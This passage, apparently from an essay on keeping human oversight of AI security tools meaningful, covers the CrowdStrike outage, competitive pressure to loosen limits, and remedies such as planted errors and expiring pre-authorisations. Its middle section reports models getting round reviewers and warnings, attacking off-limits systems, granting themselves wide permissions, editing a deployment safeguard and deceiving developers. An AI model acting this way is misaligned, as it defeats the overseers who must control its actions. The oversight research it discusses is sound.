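The example is harsher than real life in one way, because a company can usually switch off part of a tool, as Target did with automatic deletion. A company can also switch to a competitor's product, which gives it some power over a vendor whose tool is performing badly. Drexler's scheme, with its many competing services, would make switching easier. But the company would still be just as dependent on tools of that kind, and if they all isolate machines too readily, changing vendors won't help.

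### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike's defensive product Falcon caused one of the largest computer failures in history. Falcon runs deep inside Windows to watch for attacks, and CrowdStrike frequently sends it new detection data. According to the company's analysis, the software expected 21 input values for one type of rule but received only 20. A new rule made it look for the missing value, so it read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed.

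CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again each time they restarted, so somebody had to go to each one, start it in a special mode and delete the file. Hospitals postponed operations. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

These organisations were severely dependent on Falcon, but the failure was not goal-directed. The software did not crash the machines to achieve some outcome, and it would have crashed them even if that had left them exposed to attack. People also kept control of what the defence was for. Everyone wanted the machines working again, and the only difficulty was the labour needed to restore them.

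Most customers stayed with CrowdStrike after the outage, and that autumn the company reported keeping about 97% of its recurring revenue from existing customers. They may have found it too hard to leave, or they may have reasonably decided that years of good protection outweighed one terrible day.

The outage therefore counts against treating dependence as a sign that goals have drifted to the tools. It also shows that giving a tool a narrow task offers little protection when its permissions are wide. Falcon was doing a routine job, reading new detection rules, but in a part of Windows where one mistake can crash the whole computer.

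### The pressure to loosen the bounds

Gwern expects competition to weaken restrictions on AI. His essay is about "tool AIs", which only give information and leave every action to people. He argues that AI systems that act on their own will outperform tool AIs in two ways.

They will be cheaper and faster. If all but one step of a process get quicker, the slow step soon takes up nearly all the time (Amdahl's law in computing). In the accounts clerk's case, the software's steps took 10 minutes and the analyst's checks took 12, so even infinitely fast software would only cut the total from 22 minutes to 12. Going any faster would require shortening or removing the analyst's checks.

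Gwern's example is chess played by teams of humans and computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the humans mainly chose between moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, he says, human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, were deciding more and more games, and people now contribute mostly by preparing openings in advance. Gwern thinks overseers in other fields will likewise lose their skills until they cause more errors than they correct.

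Gwern also argues that systems that act learn better, because they can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, first learned to predict moves from human games but needed to play against itself to surpass people. Similarly, a security tool that could disconnect a suspicious laptop for a minute, to see whether the strange traffic stopped, would learn more than one that could only watch. Gwern adds that an agent can always decline to act, so with enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, it should do at least as well as a tool.

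The argument only partly undermines Drexler's position, because his services can themselves be agents as long as their tasks are bounded. A defensive service could practise on a simulated network, where disconnecting a laptop harms nobody, and then work under tight limits on the real one. Drexler also expects specialised services to win economically for separate reasons, and Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can slow the change. But the pressure to loosen these limits remains. At almost any point, giving a service slightly wider permissions or removing one more human check will make it perform a little better, and defenders have to keep up with attackers as well as business rivals.

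There is a good case that trust need not widen a tool's powers, because software can enforce permissions, and it doesn't get tired or come to like the tool. If the triage service's account has no right to disable other accounts, the sign-in system will refuse every attempt, even if every analyst at the hospital would have approved it. In OpenAI's most serious recent failure, earlier models working on very difficult hacking exercises overstepped their task in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI believes that limits of this general kind would have stopped it, and retrospective tests suggested that the safeguards on its public products would have done so.

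But since the incident happened, those safeguards can't have been protecting the systems involved. Enforcement in code works only where somebody has switched it on, and the people who come to trust a tool can often change its settings. The safest arrangement is therefore one where the person who would benefit from a wider permission can't grant it alone. Gibson reports that Slankamenac, like Badlani and Bansal, would give an agent less authority over actions that are hard to reverse and forbid some actions entirely. He wants business leaders to decide which processes must never be interrupted, and security staff to configure the controls accordingly.

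Code also can't enforce a limit on a service's influence. Even if code blocks the triage service from disabling an account, an analyst can still disable it on the service's recommendation.

### Whether current models keep to their limits

Enforcement would matter less if AI models reliably respected limits on their own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several tests of whether they do, comparing the model released in September with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The first three tests in the table ran at the models' highest reasoning setting, without OpenAI's usual outside safeguards.

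| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automated reviewer that had just refused an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or an access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system when a hacking exercise was too hard | 55% | 0% |
| Caused a harmful or unauthorised outcome in office tasks, with instructions on when to ask for approval | 8% | 3% |

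OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Sol's rate on the hacking exercise as 48%. Either way the improvement is large, and OpenAI built the tests of refusals and warnings after training Astra, so the model can't have been trained on them. Still, Astra looks for a way round 19% of warnings, so it does not reliably keep to its limits.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model, in simulation. A monitoring system flagged 34 of Astra's responses, or about one task in 1,600, as something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 73 of Sol's. Coding is different from security work, but at Astra's rate an agent handling 3,000 alerts a day would do something like this about twice a day.

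Some of the flagged cases look very much like exceptions turning into standing permissions, though the model granted the permissions itself. One user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would repair failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected chat, code and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions and scheduled it to run. Another user wanted an emergency change deployed from an unreviewed copy of the code. A safeguard in the deployment script allowed deployments only from the main copy, but Astra had permission to edit the script, so it added an exception and tried to deploy.

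In a separate test for OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in a simulated hacking exercise where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the exercise and attacked simulated open-source projects, sometimes inventing identities to deceive the developers. This fell to 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, so clear limits seem to help a great deal. Astra often asked the user for permission first, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

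All of these results may be misleading, because models often notice when they are being tested. Astra's written reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra might behave worse when it believes an action is real and unobserved, or better if it attacked the simulated projects only because it had worked out they were fake. The institute is investigating the second possibility.

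The improvement did not continue in the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) says it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the request without checking back. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain said the model was worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope and at reporting what it had done. OpenAI moved on to a later version and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

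A newer and more capable model, then, may be worse at keeping to its bounds. The episode also counts in favour of human control, since people tested the model, disliked what they found and stopped it, at some commercial cost. They could do so because no customer had started using GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI had found the same faults two years after hospitals had built their defences around the model, withdrawing it would have left those hospitals with only whatever manual capacity they still had.

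## Ways to keep human decisions real

A hospital that wants human approval to be a real check on its defensive AI tool has to find out, while the tool is still working, whether its analysts catch bad proposals. The remedy depends on why an analyst approves one. She may have stopped expecting errors, been swayed by the tool's answer, felt rushed because 300 other cases were waiting, or forgotten how to trace an intruder.

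| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Real errors are too rare to keep people looking | Analysts' time | Airports and laboratory searches |
| Tracking review time | Approval becomes a habit | Surveillance of staff | A proposal |
| Full review of a random sample | Nobody learns when the tool wrongly closes a case | Many hours for few discoveries | A proposal |
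| Evidence before the recommendation | The tool's answer sways the analyst | Slower decisions | Online experiments |
| Fewer, weightier escalations | Too many cases | The tool decides the rest | A simulation |
| Unaided work | Skills fade | Lost working days | A proposal |

None of this evidence comes from a trial in a working security centre, and the three proposals seem to be untested there. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most work on overseeing AI is conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks, and that research on what people do in real settings is only beginning.

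### Planted errors

Airport security officers almost never see a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) describe in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the picture of a passenger's bag, records whether the officer spots it, and gives feedback. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who spot too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

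At the European airport in the study, officers spotted 88% of the inserted weapons. They would probably spot fewer real ones. Fifty-one officers rated 600 of these images and found about a third unrealistic, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found 65% of the images of loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of the images of bags. The scores are still useful for comparing officers, because those who do well on inserted weapons also do well on certification tests.

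Planting targets can also change how people search. People miss a target more often when it is rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tried to counter this with planted targets in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026). In one experiment, 32 students looked for a T or an O among similar letters. They found 68.0% of the rare targets normally and 75.6% when the researchers added extra targets, with no significant change in false alarms.

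The benefit did not spread to other kinds of target. In another of their experiments, planting only one of the two letters did not help people find the other. Eye tracking suggested that people first looked at whatever resembled the letter they had been seeing most. An analyst who keeps seeing planted phishing emails may therefore get better at spotting phishing but no better at noticing a stolen administrator account. A security centre would have to keep varying what it plants, and attackers would still look for methods its staff hadn't thought of.

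Chen and Howe's own results are less encouraging. In Australian breast screening, two radiologists read each image. Chen and Howe compared a version of this with a single reader who also saw many planted targets, which made the workload the same. Their participants were young adults searching artificial images. The planted targets led people to report more real targets but also more false ones, with no convincing improvement in telling the two apart. They advised against a clinical trial. A comparable change in a security centre would be an analyst going from rejecting 60% of bad proposals and 5% of good ones to rejecting 70% and 15%. Her *D*, the difference between those two rates, is 0.55 either way. The change might still be worthwhile if a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm.

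Feedback on ordinary cases could even do harm. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which people who learned the answer after every case became more reluctant to report rare targets, presumably because the answer was nearly always that nothing was there. It may therefore be better to show analysts mainly the errors they missed than to tell them how every case turned out.

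### What 30 catches out of 50 would mean

A hospital plants 50 errors among its security tool's proposals over three months, and its analysts catch 30. The catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of

0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) = 0.6 ± 0.14,

or 46% to 74%. The hospital also needs to know how often the analysts reject good proposals. If they reject 5% of them, *D* is 0.55, and the review is real but leaky. If they reject 60%, *D* is zero, and they might as well have drawn lots.

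If the tool makes 20 real errors a week, and these are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, roughly 8 (5 to 11) get past the analysts. The hospital might accept that for isolating office laptops, which is easy to undo, but it shouldn't rely on the same review as the only safeguard on shutting down the laboratory system. A second reviewer might miss many of the same errors. Chen and Howe cite research in which a target that one searcher missed was one the other tended to miss too. If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors, both would miss 16% if their misses were independent, and more if they tend to miss the same ones.

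The hospital should then look at which errors its analysts missed. Suppose 25 of the planted errors were false alarms and 25 were attacks labelled "harmless", and the analysts caught 22 of the false alarms (88%) but only 8 of the attacks (32%). That gap is far too large to be chance. The weakness would be in how the analysts treat alerts the tool has cleared, and retraining everyone to be more careful would not target it.

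If the analysts caught 25 of 50 planted errors in the next quarter, the drop from 60% to 50% could easily be luck. Detecting a drop of that size reliably would take nearly 400 planted errors each quarter, which at 12 minutes apiece would take 80 hours of analysts' time. For the same reason, a manager shouldn't rank ten analysts on five planted errors each.

The catch rate also depends on how hard the errors are to spot. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 29% of planted errors when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. Overall, they caught 44% and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a *D* of 0.34. A security manager could inflate the score by planting obvious errors, so someone outside the team should choose the errors, preferably from mistakes the tool has actually made.

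Planting errors in a live system needs some care. If an analyst approves a planted proposal to isolate the laboratory server, the software must recognise it as a test and not carry it out.

### Review times and random samples

Software already records how long each review takes, so timing is easy to study. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, and for times that don't rise with the complexity of the case. An analyst who spends 40 seconds each on an incident with three events and one with sixty probably isn't reading the second.

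The length of a review doesn't show whether it was any good. A short one can be enough, as with the false alarms about drop tables. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes left hidden defects in its work. They were often highly confident even when they missed the defects, partly because they ran generic checks that couldn't expose them.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and is subject to Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being useful once people have a reason to manipulate it. Analysts who knew that their bosses were timing them could leave a case open while doing something else. The safest use of review times is probably to decide where to plant errors.

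Checking random samples can reveal alerts that a tool wrongly closed, which nobody would otherwise hear about. A person picks closed cases at random, including those the tool rated least risky, and investigates them fully without seeing its verdict. If analysts review 20 cases a day for 15 working days and find no mistakes in the 300 cases, the tool is probably wrong about fewer than 1% of the alerts it closes. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives this approximate upper limit at 95% confidence. At 45 minutes each, the reviews take 225 hours, and a tool that closes 1,000 alerts a day could still be wrong about nearly ten of them.

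A random sample of 300 cases is very unlikely to catch the worst errors. If one closed alert in 10,000 hides a real attack, the sample has only a 3% chance of including one. Planted errors are a better test of whether people would recognise a rare attack, but a random sample can reveal kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

### Evidence before the recommendation

When people see an answer before they have formed their own view, they tend to drift towards it. Designers can slow this drift with cognitive forcing, an interface design that makes people think before they can go on. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested this online with 199 people, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictures of meals and replace it. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient three times out of four. Some participants saw its advice and explanation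 immediately. Others had to choose an answer first, ask for the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Time to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Interfaces that made people think first cut the share who followed wrong advice from 64% to 48%, and didn't reduce the benefit of good advice overall. But on questions where the AI was wrong, they recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost by having the AI. Participants also found these interfaces more complex. The participants were members of the public judging photographs of food, so the percentages are weak evidence about security analysts.

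In a security centre, the analyst could see the logs and record "attack", "harmless" or "unsure" before the tool's verdict appeared. Doing this for one case in twenty would limit the extra work and still show how often the verdict changed her mind and whether the change was an improvement. This works only if the logs on her screen include the ones she needs. If the software has left out the rule that hides the bank's messages, her first answer will still depend on the tool's selection of evidence.

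Longer proposals may need a different kind of prompt. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans for writing tasks. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding mental effort. Questions about what would happen if a step changed worked less well, and the researchers concluded that combining the two may be useless or harmful. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a company that chose between such prompts by asking its staff might pick the less effective one.

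### Fewer, weightier escalations

The simulated reviewer who tires did best when the software sent her only some of the actions. How many actions people at a real centre must review depends on how well the tool identifies its own mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. That is a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks, which a buyer could not have seen from the accuracy figures alone.

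Companies usually escalate AI agents' decisions to humans according to risk. Faye (2026), in *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan*, reports a survey of 25 technology and security leaders, of whom 19 had AI agents in regular use. None of the 19 let agents take high-risk actions without human involvement. The survey is small, and it records policies without showing how carefully people read the agents' requests for approval.

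Risk alone is a poor guide to which actions a human should review. An action that looks dangerous may raise only technical questions that software answers better, while one that looks minor may depend on something the software can't know, such as whether a hospital ward can work from paper records for an hour. An analyst has something to contribute to the second kind of case and is more likely to stay alert when reviewing it.

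### Periods of unaided work

A reviewer with plenty of time and all the evidence may still be unable to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues propose that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. In a security centre, each analyst could spend a day a month reconstructing old incidents from raw logs and checking her account against the known outcome. For a team of ten, this would take 120 working days a year, a little over half of a full-time job. Switching the tool off during a live shift would be more realistic, but it would help real attackers.

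The evidence for unaided practice is indirect. The studies of colonoscopy and airline pilots suggest that some skills weaken when people rely on automation, but they didn't measure how much unaided practice would prevent that loss. If the pilot findings apply here, the exercises should concentrate on piecing together what happened.

Exercises would also measure how long an analyst needs to trace an intruder without the tool. If that time rises from 40 minutes to 90 over two years, the hospital learns how dependent it has become before it has to switch anything off. Few organisations seem to rehearse even obvious emergencies. In the survey Faye reports, only four of the 25 leaders had tested a scenario in which an AI system or agent caused an incident, and eleven admitted gaps in their ability to reconstruct what their agents had done.

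### Setting rules instead of approving actions

People could also write rules for when software may act, instead of approving each action. If a hospital's staff approve 40 computer isolations every working day, at 30 seconds each, they spend about 83 hours a year on approvals that mostly get no thought. That would be ample time to decide when software may isolate a computer.

A pre-authorisation with limits and an expiry date might read:

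- The software may isolate office computers, but not ward computers or servers.
- It may isolate no more than 20 computers an hour.
- It must reconnect each computer after four hours unless an analyst has confirmed the infection.
- This permission ends on 31 March unless the heads of nursing and security both renew it.

The first line puts the hospital's priorities into a form that software can follow. An emergency permission granted at three in the morning normally stays until someone removes it, so it can remain in place simply because everybody is busy. The expiry date ends the permission unless someone justifies keeping it.

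These limits have drawbacks. If ransomware reaches 200 computers in ten minutes, the software will hit its cap just when speed matters most and have to wake someone up. A permission could also lapse over a holiday. And a rule leaves open whether a particular case fits it. The Patriot crews had a sensible rule about anti-radiation missiles, but the system mistakenly applied it to a Tornado jet.

Writing rules restores the staff's real authority if the rules would have been different had the staff wanted something different. To get the rules they want, staff need to see what each rule does. Before renewing a rule, the hospital could replay it on the last three months of incidents. The replay might show that the rule would have isolated 212 computers, nine of them wrongly, and closed radiology for two hours. The head of nursing can judge whether that is acceptable even if she can't read the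 rule's technical conditions.

Renewing the rules could easily become a rubber stamp too, though. A hospital with 200 rules that expire every three months has 800 renewals a year, more than three every working day. If an AI service drafts the rules and adds a reassuring summary, a busy manager will renew them just as analysts approve alerts. The consequences would be worse, because a renewal granted without real review could let through hundreds of bad isolations instead of one.

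The hospital can test renewals the way it tests approvals, by planting a plainly bad rule among them, such as one that lets the software disconnect infusion pumps. It should also have few enough rules for people to discuss each one. Pre-authorisation with 15 rules that lapse once a year would probably give staff more control than they had over 10,000 approvals, but with 200 rules I would expect it to give them less, and fewer people would notice.

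### Drexler's case for institutions

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that organisations use "authority, delegation, accountability, review" to get dependable work from people without controlling their thoughts, and that the same structure can steer very capable AI. In the hospital, the board would have the authority to put care first and would delegate isolation to a service with a fixed task and limited permissions. A named manager would answer for the results, and a separate group would review them and revise the plan.

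He thinks AI suits these roles better than people do, because people bring their own ambitions to work. Competing planners, critics and monitors would make the whole system trustworthy without anyone having to trust each part, and he writes that no single component would be critical.

If the humans' choices are critical, the structure needs some evidence that they are paying attention, and if they aren't critical, it is hard to see how the humans direct anything. Drexler could answer that people are there to set the direction, and that critics would still catch a dangerous plan even if the board approved everything without scrutiny. This is a good answer about accidents but a weaker one about drift, because critics judge plans against the objectives they have, and a board that approves everything won't notice when those objectives no longer match what it wants.

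Human institutions have this weakness too. Drexler cites, as an example of a successful institution, the kind that sent spacecraft to the Moon. NASA did that, but it also launched the space shuttle Challenger after engineers had warned about the cold.

### AI systems that check one another

In Anthropic's experiment, an AI reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, so AI is useful for checking AI. But adding more checkers doesn't always help. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers all running on the same model.

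In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions called for catching at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but the data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose what to sacrifice. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the detection rate of the teams' software was about 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. With two weaker models, the gap was about five points or less. On a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so the size of the gap is hard to predict.

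In the sepsis task, the main reason for the gap was diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, and when they saw that it was missing patients, they were more likely to leave the problem to someone else. Statistically, these behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less of the gap in the recommender task.

Neither having the agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. Naming one agent as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and able to change any part of it, increased the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of about 26 percentage points. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification was the most reliable fix. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and their agents cooperated, so the results are weaker evidence against Drexler's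 scheme, which relies on varied systems with opposed roles.

A safety lead sees the whole picture (integration) and acts without waiting for a request (initiative). Making an AI agent the lead may produce safer software, but it hands over two abilities that people should keep, according to the drift argument. A security centre could let the AI lead test everything and halt the work when it finds a problem, but leave the choice between missed patients and higher costs to a person.

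### Article 14 and Green's critique

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. For some systems that identify people at a distance, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

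In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Even then, the duties won't apply to many security tools because, according to the act's preamble, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure.

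Requiring overseers to be aware of automation bias is a modest requirement, since training and instructions haven't reliably prevented the bias. Mitchell and colleagues observe that rules of this kind barely address whether overseers can realistically do what is required of them at each decision. For instance, the article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A provider could supply a stop button and a warning about over-reliance, and the overseer might still approve everything.

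Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies assign to them. The requirement then makes a flawed system look acceptable, because a human is supposedly there to catch its mistakes. When something goes wrong, that person is blamed instead of the officials who bought the system and the company that built it.

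Green would require a public body to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and to give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve this justification.

Human review can be worth having even when it is poor. The analysts in Microsoft's phishing experiment still caught about half of the threats that the agent had cleared. Green's argument is compatible with this, because he objects to using reviewers to excuse an agent that clears too many threats. His argument also suggests a second use for planted errors, which is to show how well human review works before a tool is purchased. If reviewers caught 30 of 50 planted errors in a trial, a regulator might reasonably let the hospital's tool isolate laptops but not let it act on anything in the laboratory.
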